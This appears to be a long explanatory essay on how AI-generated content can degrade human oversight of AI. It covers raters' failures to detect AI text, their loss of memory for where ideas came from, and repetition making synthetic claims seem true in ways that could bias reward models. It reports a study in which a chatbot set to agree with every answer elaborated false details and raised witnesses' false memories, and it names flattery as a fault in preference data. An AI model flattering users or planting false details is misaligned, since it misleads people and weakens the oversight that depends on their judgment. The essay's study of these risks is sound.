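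Chatbots can be good or very bad at telling whether a picture is AI-generated. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% on Kim and colleagues' portraits, better than adults in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also flagged 23% of the real photographs, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 87% of all the pictures as AI-generated. Across the 19 models tested, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once when the researchers repeated the test, mostly with different example pictures.

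An overseer can run a detector on whatever is in front of her, but not on a page she read months ago and no longer remembers. A developer could instead have software scan what raters read as they read it. This would provide the count of exposures that an audit needs, but it would also mean monitoring raters' reading.

### Recognising an item and knowing its effect

Even if every reader in the lottery experiment had recognised the insomnia article as AI-written, it could still have raised support for answer A by the same 12 percentage points. Conversely, a rater could mistake the article for a doctor's work and ignore it because she was never interested in supplements.

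Recognising the article as synthetic might still reduce its effect. Researchers could test this by telling a randomly chosen half of the readers where the article came from. Comparing readers who recognised it with readers who didn't would be a poor test, because those who recognised it may also know more about AI or read more carefully.

Knowing an item's origin can also change a judgment by itself. Zhu and Molnar's participants read the same emails but rated the sender much lower when they believed AI had written the emails. A rater who spots AI text may likewise mark it down because of its origin, whether or not its content had swayed her. She could easily mistake that lower score for a correction of the text's influence on her.

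An overseer can correctly identify who wrote a text but still be wrong about where its ideas came from. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could recognise AI-generated ideas in stories that people had written in their own words. Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 98% of cases, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. A rater produces the same kind of text when she asks a chatbot which answer is better and then explains its verdict in her own words. A project lead reading her explanation may correctly conclude that a person wrote it and still adopt the chatbot's opinion.

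## Can people remember which ideas came from AI?

A rater who has just asked a chatbot which answer is better knows that the opinion she is repeating came from the chatbot. A month later, she may still hold the opinion but not remember where she got it. Psychologists call memory for the opinion "item memory" and memory for its origin "source memory", and people can lose source memory while keeping item memory. Once the page or chat is no longer in front of her, an overseer needs source memory to know where she got an idea.

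### How people work out where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the leading account of source monitoring, the mental process of working out where a memory or idea came from. According to this account, people have to infer a memory's origin from what it contains, because memories are not labeled with their origin.

Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia article also called *Source Monitoring*, describe the main clues to where a memory came from: perceptual detail, such as the look of a page or the sound of a voice; context, meaning when and where something happened; and traces of mental effort, since people may remember the work of thinking something up. Memories of imagined events usually have less perceptual detail and more traces of effort than memories of real ones. A vivid memory therefore seems like something the person saw, and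 one with traces of effort seems like something they thought of. These clues can mislead, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events.

People usually make this inference quickly and without noticing. When the clues are weak, people may rely on how familiar an idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. Familiarity can also make a claim seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. People can also reason more slowly, as when someone who clearly remembers Frank talking at a party then recalls that Frank was out of town that night. Johnson and Mitchell say that people tend to do this when a mistake would have serious consequences. People make more errors when they are distracted or hurried, or when the possible sources resemble each other.

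This process is difficult with chatbot conversations because they appear in the same window and typeface, often in a similar tone, and so leave few details that distinguish one from another.

### False details and borrowed ideas

The misinformation effect is the tendency to remember false details learned after an event as part of the event itself. A classic experiment by Loftus and Palmer showed how easily later information can affect what people report. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which people watched a film of a car accident and then estimated the cars' speed. Their estimates varied markedly with the verb used in the question, such as "collided", "bumped" or "hit".

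People could give a different estimate because they guessed differently, even if their memory hadn't changed, so researchers now usually test memory for specific details. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene, 2024) describes the standard method, in which people witness an event, receive false information about it, and then try to recall the original. For example, someone might see a thief carrying a spanner, read that he carried a screwdriver, and later remember seeing the screwdriver.

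The source monitoring explanation is that she remembers the screwdriver from the description but attributes it to the scene. Some researchers argue instead that she never took in what the thief was carrying, and the description filled the gap. If she has confused two sources, prompting her to think about where she came across the detail could help. Brassil and colleagues cite experiments in which drawing attention to the misinformation reduced its effect. If she never noticed the spanner, only a closer look at the original event would have helped.

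Unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, is mistaking someone else's idea for one's own. Brown and Murphy began the experimental research in 1989. They had groups take turns suggesting solutions to a problem, then asked each person to recall their own suggestions and think of new ones. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports that people claimed other people's ideas in 3% to 9% of cases. A 2013 review, *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, identifies source monitoring as the most plausible explanation.

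People are much more likely to claim someone else's idea as their own if they have worked on it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had students in groups of four invent new uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. The students then pictured some of the group's ideas, wrote down three improvements to each of several others, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they listed the ideas they thought had been their own. The average student claimed 0.26 ideas that were actually other people's from the untouched set, 0.50 from the set they had pictured, and about 1.4 from each of two sets they had improved. The difference between the untouched and pictured sets was not statistically significant.

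The students made this error as often when improving ideas for an older person's use as for their own, so they were not simply claiming ideas that suited them. Perfect and Stark propose that improving an idea resembles inventing one and leaves similar traces of mental effort, whereas the traces left by picturing an idea are easier to tell apart from those of inventing one. In earlier experiments, people still made the error when they had a financial incentive to avoid it, so motivation alone does not prevent it.

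People also mistake their own ideas for someone else's. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016), participants made more source errors when recalling a partner's ideas than when recalling their own, because they included ideas they had contributed themselves. People therefore do not always take credit when they are unsure. They can also plagiarise from a computer. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people who took turns with a "computer partner" at finding words in puzzles plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had, although the task was also different.

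### The AI Memory Gap experiment

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people who had worked with a modern chatbot remembered where ideas came from. The 184 participants lived in the United States and Britain, and three quarters used AI tools at least several times a week. Each received eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and gave five ideas for each problem, writing each idea as a few keywords. They worked alone on half the problems and used a chatbot for the other half, where they had to paste in its words instead of typing their own.

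Participants then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again half alone and half with the chatbot. In some cases the idea and the sentence both came from the participant, in some both came from AI, and in the rest one came from each.

About a week later, participants saw these 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They did not see the original keywords. Fewer than 10% of participants had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first.

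| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants. People usually remembered working on the material, although the figure fell from 97.6% when they had used no AI to 87.9% when AI had supplied both parts. They had much more trouble remembering where ideas came from.

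When participants had written a sentence about an AI idea themselves, they correctly attributed the idea to the AI only 37.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 33.6% to 41.9%) and said it was their own 62% of the time. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, which is above the whole interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The experiments on improving ideas suggest that the effort of writing the sentence led participants to the wrong answer.

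Participants could partly tell AI's ideas from their own, even though they scored below 50%. When both the idea and the sentence were their own, they credited the idea to AI only 7.6% of the time. They were about five times as likely to credit AI when it had supplied the idea. But whenever they had written the sentence themselves, they leaned heavily towards answering "on my own".

When AI had written the sentence, the opposite happened, and participants credited 36% of their own ideas to AI. Their answers about who came up with an idea tended to follow who wrote the sentence, a shortcut that works whenever both came from the same source. This complicates Zindulka and colleagues' recommendation to use AI for all of a task or none of it so that people remember sources better. People who work this way may give more correct answers mainly because the shortcut happens to be right.

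### Separating memory from guessing

People can name the right source without remembering it. To estimate how often this happened, Zindulka and colleagues used a multinomial processing tree, a model that divides each answer into steps and gives each step a probability. A participant first recognises a sentence or fails to. If she recognises it, she remembers the source with probability s. If she does not remember the source, she guesses "AI" with probability β. Among the sentences she recognises, her chances of being right are

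P(correct when the source is AI) = s + (1 − s)β

P(correct when the source is herself) = s + (1 − s)(1 − β)

For ideas, the researchers estimated s at 0.39 and β at 0.43. These values give 65% correct answers for AI ideas and 74% for people's own, or about 70% overall. People could therefore score 70% while remembering the source only 39% of the time and guessing otherwise. For sentences, they remembered the source 62% of the time, and when they had forgotten it, they guessed "AI" 60% of the time.

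The model uses one guessing rate for all of a participant's ideas, so it can't show how the sentence affected her guesses. The percentages in the table allow a rough estimate, which Zindulka and colleagues did not report. Adding the two formulas gives 1 + s. For ideas that participants had written up themselves, the two percentages add up to 130.1%, so s is about 0.30 and the estimated rate of guessing "AI" is 11%. For ideas that AI had written up, s is about 0.43 and the guessing rate is 63%. The guessing rate therefore differed far more between the two cases than real memory did.

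Participants had little sense of how badly they were doing. Their average confidence about the source of an idea was 85.2 out of 100 when they had used no AI and 80.0 when they had written up an AI idea themselves. Confidence fell by about 5 points, while accuracy fell by 55. When the idea and the sentence came from different sources, participants were not reliably more confident in their correct answers about the idea than in their wrong ones. At the end, they overestimated their total scores by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

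### What the experiment leaves uncertain

The better results for sentences may not come entirely from memory. Participants could see the sentences on the screen, and 58% said that features such as tone, grammar or length sometimes helped them decide. Zindulka and colleagues argue that this can't have mattered much, because people usually score close to chance when they try to identify AI text. But Russell and colleagues found that people who often use AI for writing can be very good at it, and most of Zindulka and colleagues' participants were frequent AI users. Those participants also had to recognise only their own writing, which is easier than recognising human writing in general.

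What counts as an AI idea is also somewhat unclear. A participant could have suggested an idea to the chatbot and pasted in its shorter version, which would make "on my own" a reasonable answer. But this can't explain the 37.7%, because the same doubt applies to AI ideas with AI sentences, and participants credited AI for 79.3% of those.

The experiment also had no human partner for comparison, so it shows that people lose track of sources when they work with AI, but not that they would do better with a colleague. Brown and Murphy's groups made the same kind of mistake. But a colleague may remember making a suggestion and can correct the mistake, while a chatbot's contribution may be recorded only in a saved conversation.

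### AI that adds false details

In the AI Memory Gap experiment, people misremembered where real ideas came from. AI can also lead people to remember things that never happened. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 photographs. After a two-minute game of Pac-Man, participants saw a second set with the label "AI-enhanced image". For some participants, AI had changed details in 12 of these photographs, for example by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs.

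People who saw the unedited photographs twice gave false answers to an average of 2.3 of the 12 questions about them. The average was 3.8 for people who saw edited versions and 4.6 for those who saw short AI videos made from the edited versions. Participants knew that the second set was different, but not which details had changed. Because every group saw the label, the experiment can't show whether the label reduced errors, only that it didn't prevent them.

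Chan and colleagues tested whether conversation can create false memories. They showed 200 people a silent video of a robbery and asked most of them 25 questions about it, five of which contained false details. One question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. One group answered in a questionnaire, and a second answered a chatbot that only asked the questions. A third group talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to agree with every answer, and that chatbot sometimes elaborated on the false details. The control group skipped this step.

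| What participants did after the video | False memories soon afterwards | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Questionnaire | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, not of participants. The chatbot that only asked questions did not produce significantly more false memories than the questionnaire, so the confirmation seems to have mattered more than the use of a chatbot. Over the week, the gap between the confirming chatbot and the control group shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group's mistakes increased. An ordinary chatbot would not always agree with a mistaken witness, but flattery of users' beliefs is one of the faults Lambert warns about in preference data.

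An engineer who reads an AI agent's log and then its summary is in a similar position to these witnesses. If the summary mentions a test that the agent never ran, she may later remember seeing the test in the log. Unlike a witness to a robbery, she can check her memory against the log.

### When jurors misremember the evidence

Research on jurors comes closer to showing how source errors affect decisions. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (Cullen, Dilevski and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Thorley and colleagues. Participants watched a video of a trial and then read a transcript of jurors discussing it. Half read a version in which the jurors made six false statements that favoured the prosecution. They were more likely than the others to remember those statements as trial evidence, and those who did were more likely to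 find the defendant guilty.

This does not prove that the memory error changed the verdict. Someone who already thought the defendant was guilty might have found it easier to believe that the trial included further evidence against him.

Cullen and colleagues' own two experiments, with 275 and 339 mock jurors, had less consistent results. In the first, jurors more often misremembered false statements as trial evidence when the statements favoured the prosecution. In the second, they did so more often when the statements favoured the defence, and these statements also moved their decisions towards the defence. The judge instructed some jurors in the second experiment about misinformation in deliberation, but this affected neither their memory nor their decisions.

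Raters could make the same kind of mistake when they discuss a difficult case. Suppose one rater says a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, a claim she got from a chatbot. Another rater may later remember the claim as coming from the medical reference the project supplied, and give it more weight than she would give a chatbot's opinion.

### Wrong expectations about one's own memory

People could protect themselves by writing down the sources they are likely to forget, but they are not good at predicting which ones those are. In *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion*, Schaper and Bayen (2025) tested this in two experiments with about 120 people each. Participants studied objects, each paired with a kitchen or a bathroom, and predicted how likely they were to remember each object's room.

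People usually remember an odd pairing, such as shampoo in a kitchen, at least as well as a natural one, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom, but they expect to remember the natural one better. Schaper and Bayen gave some participants a seven-minute explanation of this illusion before they began. The explanation made their predictions less wrong but did not fully correct them. Some participants kept their old belief, and others accepted the new one without applying it properly.

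In earlier experiments, people who could choose which pairs to restudy tended to choose the unusual ones, which needed it least. A rater might similarly make a note of a chatbot's surprising suggestions and trust herself to remember where the ordinary ones came from. The ordinary ones are also easier to mistake for her own ideas, because she could have thought of them herself.

### How a chatbot's criterion becomes the rater's own

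Suppose a rater starts judging medical answers in March and asks a chatbot what a good one should contain. One of its suggestions is that the answer should say which symptoms require a doctor. She rewrites this in her own words in her notes, adds that the symptoms should appear near the top, and applies the rule to 300 comparisons. In May, her project lead asks where the rule came from.

She remembers little perceptual detail from the conversation because it looked like dozens of others. But she has many memory traces of the mental effort of rewording, refining and using the rule. The rule is also familiar and fits what she believes about medicine, so she sincerely concludes that she worked it out from experience.

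Her situation resembles the one in which participants were right only 37.7% of the time, and is in some ways worse. They wrote one sentence about each idea, whereas she spent two months developing hers. Perfect and Stark report that improving ideas once can triple the rate of unconscious plagiarism, and that doing so twice can multiply it by as much as 13. But she has to remember the origin of only one rule, which matters to her work, rather than 40 ideas from an online experiment.

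A developer might try to track such rules by asking raters which of their criteria came from AI. Suppose the raters have 100 criteria, all in their own words, and 40 came from AI. If they were as accurate as Zindulka and colleagues' participants, they would attribute about 15 of those 40 to AI, along with about 5 of the other 60. The developer would conclude that AI had supplied about 20 criteria, half the true number, even though everyone had answered honestly.

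Saved conversations would be more reliable. Zindulka and colleagues did not let participants look at their chat histories, but the rater could search hers and find the conversation from March. The researchers also suggest tools that record which passages came from AI. Such records would not include a page the rater read elsewhere or a suggestion that a colleague repeated to her.

### Forgetting a source and being influenced by it

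The rater's mistake about the rule's origin does not prove that the chatbot changed her judgments. Before March, she may already have preferred answers that listed warning signs, in which case the chatbot only put her preference into words. She could also have remembered the conversation perfectly and still followed the chatbot's advice in every comparison. Zindulka and colleagues measured whether people remembered the source of their ideas. They did not test whether those ideas affected later decisions or whether writing with AI changes people's opinions.

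A developer could test whether forgetting matters by giving a group of raters a criterion from a chatbot, waiting two months, and then reminding a randomly chosen half of them where it came from. If the reminded raters then chose differently from the others, the others' choices must have depended partly on not having the source in mind.

The AI Memory Gap results also apply less directly to people who only read AI text. Reading usually leaves fewer traces of mental effort than writing, and Perfect and Stark's students rarely claimed ideas they had merely pictured. Someone who reads an AI-written page about a supplement is therefore less likely to think she came up with the claim herself, but she may attribute it to another outside source, such as her doctor.

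A reader may also never notice the source. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, had 383 adults in Germany read a short text on nutrition with a note directly below it saying that ChatGPT had written it. Shortly afterwards, 58.5% of them said the text had not mentioned who wrote it. The experiment doesn't show how many of them overlooked the note and how many forgot it.

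Readers sometimes notice such labels. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 94.6% of the people who saw an AI label believed AI had written the message. The two experiments asked different questions, but the prominence of the label may also explain much of the difference in results. Without a label, a reader could remember exactly which page a claim came from and still not know that AI wrote it.

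## Does repetition make synthetic claims seem true?

Readers can forget an AI-written page and still find its claims familiar when they see them again. That familiarity can make the claims seem truer, which is known as the illusory truth effect. A rater who read about the insomnia supplement in March could therefore, in May, favour an answer that recommends it without thinking of the article.

### How familiarity turns into belief

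Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated the effect in 1977. They asked college students to judge plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others were false, such as the claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it is a rodent). Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, report that students judged the repeated statements truer with each session, equally for true and false statements.

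The most common explanation involves processing fluency, the ease with which someone reads, recalls or understands something. Ease and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people mistake this ease for evidence that the statement is true. People also rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read or the speaker is easy to understand, even without repetition, which supports this explanation. Clear AI prose might therefore gain some credibility on first reading.

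Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) report in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* that researchers have also reversed the effect by leading people to associate ease of processing with falsehood. Their review describes a second explanation, in which repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement, making the statement seem more coherent. The two explanations are compatible, because a coherent statement is also easier to process.

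Believing that a statement has been repeated can also make it seem truer. In an experiment from *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments* (Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues, 2024), the first round of statements was unreadable. Participants later rated statements as truer if the researchers said those statements had appeared in that round. Participants hadn't been able to read them earlier, which would have made them easier to process, so they must have treated repetition itself as a reason for belief.

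### How large the effect is

Ye and colleagues pooled 182 studies from 1977 to 2025, with 31,184 participants. In a typical study, people see some statements and later judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. Participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), a fairly small effect.

This figure includes a correction for signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results. Results from small studies vary a lot by chance, so some should show no effect, but few in this literature did. An earlier review found a statistically significant effect in 96% of studies. The correction is uncertain because the method is less accurate when studies differ as much as these do. Ye and colleagues also had concerns about the quality of 139 of the 182 studies,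 mostly because researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, but effects in the other 43 were not reliably different.

The true effect varies widely around the average. Ye and colleagues' estimates imply a standard deviation of about 0.45 between experiments, so the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.25. Some of this variation comes from differences in what people read and what they did while reading it.

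| Condition | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| People only read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| People judged the statements' truth at first | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| A cue at first exposure indicated that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |
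| More than a week passed before the test | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 |
| The wording stayed the same | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| The wording changed but the meaning did not | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 |

These averages don't adjust for other differences between the studies. Only 16 results involved changed wording, and the difference between identical and changed wording was not statistically significant. Still, changing the words does not seem to remove the effect, which matters because AI systems often express the same claim in many ways.

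The effect can also last. On average, it was not reliably smaller after more than a week than on the same day, and *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* cites an experiment that found it after months. What a rater reads in March could therefore still affect her judgments in May, though few studies have tested such long gaps.

### Many repetitions

Most experiments repeat a statement only a few times. Hassan and Barber showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another, then asked them a week later to judge whether the statements were true. Belief rose with more repetitions, but by less each time, and the largest increase came from seeing a statement a second time.

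The increases roughly followed a logarithmic curve. If belief rises in proportion to log(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier exposures, then 27 exposures raise it only about 4.8 times as much as one does. Thousands of copies of a claim therefore wouldn't make it thousands of times more convincing to any one reader. They would mainly make her more likely to see it at all, and the first exposure affects her later judgment most.

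Too much repetition can also make readers suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which a newspaper article repeated one claim up to seven times. Repetition made the claim seem truer, but some readers saw it as an attempt to persuade them and so believed the claim less. Copies on separate websites are less likely to raise this suspicion, because no single page repeats the claim.

### Does knowledge protect people?

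In 2015, Fazio and colleagues reported that repetition increased belief even in statements that contradicted people's knowledge, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". They proposed that people judge a statement true if it is easy to process, and consult their knowledge only if it isn't. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) compared this model with one in which people consult their knowledge first and rely on ease of processing only when knowledge fails. In a reanalysis, existing data fitted both models about equally well, but two new experiments with 324 people favoured the knowledge-first model.

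Repetition can mislead expert overseers much more if they judge a claim by how easy it is to process before they consult what they know. Suppose an expert reads a false claim, can recall the relevant fact 80% of the time, and otherwise guesses at even odds. She accepts the claim 10% of the time. Now suppose repetition adds a 20% chance that the claim seems true just because it is easy to process. She accepts it 12% of the time if she consults her knowledge first, but 28% of the time if she relies on ease first.

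Even in the more hopeful model, knowledge protects people only when they can recall it. Firm opinions offer less protection. Among people who accepted climate science, one earlier exposure to a climate-skeptical claim raised belief in it by about half a point on a six-point scale (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024, *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*). Repetition raised their belief in claims typical of climate scientists by a similar amount, so they still found those claims more believable overall, by about the same margin.

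### Who is susceptible, and do they know it?

*A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) reanalysed 32 studies to find out how well truth-effect experiments measure differences between people. Earlier work suggests that repetition either increases a person's belief in a claim or has no effect on it, and that nobody consistently believes repeated claims less. Repetition also increases belief among professional fact-checkers. Studies of whether personality or thinking style predicts susceptibility have given conflicting results, perhaps because many measured each person's susceptibility too imprecisely.

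A developer who wanted to measure each rater's susceptibility could estimate how many statements to use from Zajdler and Schnuerch's formula:

reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

The developer would need about 36 repeated statements (L = 36) and 36 new ones per rater to reach a reliability of 0.75. Reliability is how closely results would agree if the same people took the test twice, with 1 being perfect agreement. This estimate uses the median γ of 0.41, where γ is the size of real differences between people relative to the noise in a single judgment.

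Asking raters how susceptible they are to repetition would not be a reliable way to find out. Mattavelli and colleagues had people predict how repetition would affect their truth judgments, then tested them two days later. People underestimated the effect, especially on themselves, and their predictions had no significant relationship to their actual susceptibility. People who used their own estimates to correct their judgments would therefore usually correct too little.

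Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, found that people are also more confident in their judgments of repeated information, whether or not it is true. Feeling certain about a judgment therefore doesn't show that it is reliable, and a rater who checks only the claims she feels unsure about may skip the familiar ones.

### When trusting familiar claims is reasonable

People who know nothing else about a claim often have some reason to believe it more if they have encountered it before. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so people who try to be accurate will repeat the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) add in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that people often choose trustworthy company and reliable news sources.

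This defence works best if people repeat true claims more often than false ones and their sources are independent. To see why independence matters, suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a website is 1.5 times as likely to publish it if it is true. After n independent websites publish the claim, the odds that it is true are

odds = 1.5ⁿ

If five websites support the claim independently, the odds that it is true are about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. But if one AI model produced the claim and the five websites copied it without checking, the five pages provide only as much evidence as one. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%, but a reader who thought the pages were independent would still put it at 88%.

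A chatbot can give the same claim to thousands of people, who may each publish it in different words under their own names, so the copies look independent. Newspapers also reprint reports from news agencies, but they often name the agency. Agreement between two different models may not be independent evidence either, because both may have learned the claim from the same web pages. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on cognitive bias in language models, notes that repetition in training data can make models confident in claims that are common but wrong.

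If models are right more often than wrong, familiarity with a claim is still weak evidence that it is true. Belief grows more slowly with each repetition, so people do not treat every copy as a full piece of new evidence. But a copy that nobody checked adds no evidence, so even a small increase in belief is a mistake.

Experiments suggest that people are poor at discounting repetition. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, 84 people evaluated four options after reading information about them, some of it repeated. The repetition favoured the two weaker options and shifted evaluations by about 15 points, while the real difference in the information shifted them by only about 5. Telling people to ignore the repetitions helped slightly. The task is close to that of raters, who also have to choose between competing options.

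Bell and colleagues tested whether people become more cautious when many of their sources are untrustworthy. They showed 527 people statements about products, most of them labeled as coming from either advertising or scientific studies. Advertising made up 60% of the statements for one group and 20% for the other, but repetition increased belief in both groups. So even if raters know that much of the web is synthetic, they may not trust familiar claims any less.

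### What a familiar claim does to a comparison

Suppose two answers are equally good, and a familiar claim raises a rater's impression of answer A by 0.37 standard deviations. If her impressions of the two answers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The probability that A wins is

P(A wins) = Φ(0.37 / √2) ≈ 0.60

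where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a value. The familiar answer therefore wins about 60% of the time instead of 50%. A reward model trained on many such choices would learn a Bradley-Terry score gap of ln(0.603 / 0.397), or about 0.42, between two equally good answers.

| Boost from familiarity (standard deviations) | Where the figure comes from | A wins | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
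| 0.37 | Overall average | 60% | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | More than a week between exposure and test | 57% | 0.28 |
| 0.17 | News headlines | 55% | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | People judged truth at first exposure | 53% | 0.11 |

Familiarity would rarely overturn a clear difference in quality, but it would lead the reward model to underestimate that difference. If B were better by half a standard deviation, A would win 36% of the time without the boost and 46% with it.

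The 60% figure is probably too high for a single comparison. Many studies calculate the standard deviation from each participant's average rating across many statements, and averages vary less than single judgments. If single judgments vary twice as much, the same boost is only 0.185 standard deviations, and A is rated higher about 55% of the time.

### Why trivia may be a poor guide

Researchers choose trivia that people are unlikely to know, because repetition has less effect on firm beliefs. They also usually stop participants from looking up the answers, whereas a rater may have instructions to check facts. Jiang and colleagues excluded 46 people across two experiments for looking up answers. An AI answer also contains many claims, so one familiar claim may have little effect on a rater's view of the whole answer.

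Results also differ between experiments on trivia. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) reports a registered replication in which 296 people rated false statements that most people find rather implausible. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.15 points on a six-point scale for trivia and by 0.08 points for conspiracy theories. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, repeated trivia gained 0.73 points on a similar scale, but the sample was small (51 people), the repeated statements were all plausible, and some had appeared several times.

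Other differences could make the effect stronger outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that showed people a statement several times before the test, as the web might. Of the 204 results for which they could determine what participants had been told, 163 came from people warned at first exposure that some statements might be false. Most web pages carry no such warning. It is therefore unclear whether 0.37 is too high or too low for synthetic claims in everyday reading.

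### Remedies at first exposure and later

The most effective precaution is to judge a claim's accuracy when first reading it. When participants did this in Bell and colleagues' second experiment, repetition no longer made statements seem truer. Judging accuracy may prompt people to recall what they already know, so that they rely less on how easy the claim is to process when they see it again. But Ye and colleagues note that the benefit seems to fade after about two days, so it might not protect a rater for months.

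Evidence on warnings at first exposure is less consistent. In an experiment reported in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026), warning people that half the statements were false lowered their ratings of repeated statements but not of new ones. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites research in which the illusory truth effect was much larger when people didn't know how many statements were false.

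Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from such warnings. The average effect of repetition was 0.34 with a warning and 0.44 without one. But they excluded studies of interventions to reduce the effect, and for 162 of the 366 results they could not tell whether participants had been warned. Experiments that assign warnings at random are better evidence, so such warnings probably reduce the effect but do not remove it.

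A general warning at the time of judgment seems to help less. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, the average effect was 0.38 with a warning and 0.37 without one. A warning about the illusory truth effect itself may work better, but Zajdler and Schnuerch report that it reduces the effect without eliminating it.

An overseer who read a synthetic claim months ago can no longer be warned beforehand or asked to judge its accuracy when she first reads it, but she can still benefit from specific information about it. In Ye and colleagues' data, people who learned at the end of the first phase that a statement was false were much less affected by repetition, although only seven results involved such delayed feedback. A developer could give raters a list of common false claims in their subject, but only if someone has already identified them.

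Checking a reliable source is still the safer correction. The instructions could tell raters to check every factual claim that decides a comparison, however sure they feel. This would take longer, and the source would have to be independent of the synthetic pages, since a second website that repeated the same AI output would make the problem worse.

### Evidence on repeated synthetic content

The closest evidence from people comes from an eight-country survey. In *Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes*, Ahmed, Bee and colleagues (2024) found that people who had already seen a deepfake were more likely to believe its claim than people seeing it for the first time. The survey had 8,070 participants and used deepfakes of Kim Kardashian, Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise, according to Times Higher Education's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes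 makes you more likely to believe it*.

The survey doesn't establish that the first viewing increased belief, because the researchers did not decide who had seen the videos. People who had seen them may already have been more inclined to believe such claims, or may have spent more time around others who believed them. Randomly assigning people to see the videos would distinguish the effect of viewing from these other explanations.

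Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did control exposure in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, but they tested whether people could recognise deepfakes, not whether they believed the claims in them. They had 110 people judge 40 videos, told them the right answer after each one, and then showed them the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% with one set of videos and from 59.5% to 68.2% with another. People mistook fewer fakes for real videos the second time, so familiarity did not make the fakes more convincing overall. But everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't show what repetition would have done without it. The modest gains also show that people retained little after learning the answer for every video.

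No published study appears to have tested whether repeated AI-generated claims change the choices of people who rate AI answers. There is little reason to expect AI authorship to stop repetition from making claims seem true, since repetition makes a claim easier to process whoever wrote it, and the effect occurs even when people know that a source is unreliable. Researchers could measure the size of the effect on raters by randomly varying how many AI-written pages about an invented supplement each rater reads.

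### Repetition in language models

Replacing human raters with AI systems would not necessarily avoid the problem. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák tested four small language models in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (September 2026). Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed. It then rated that post's claim and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers used 100 statements and collected 336,000 ratings.

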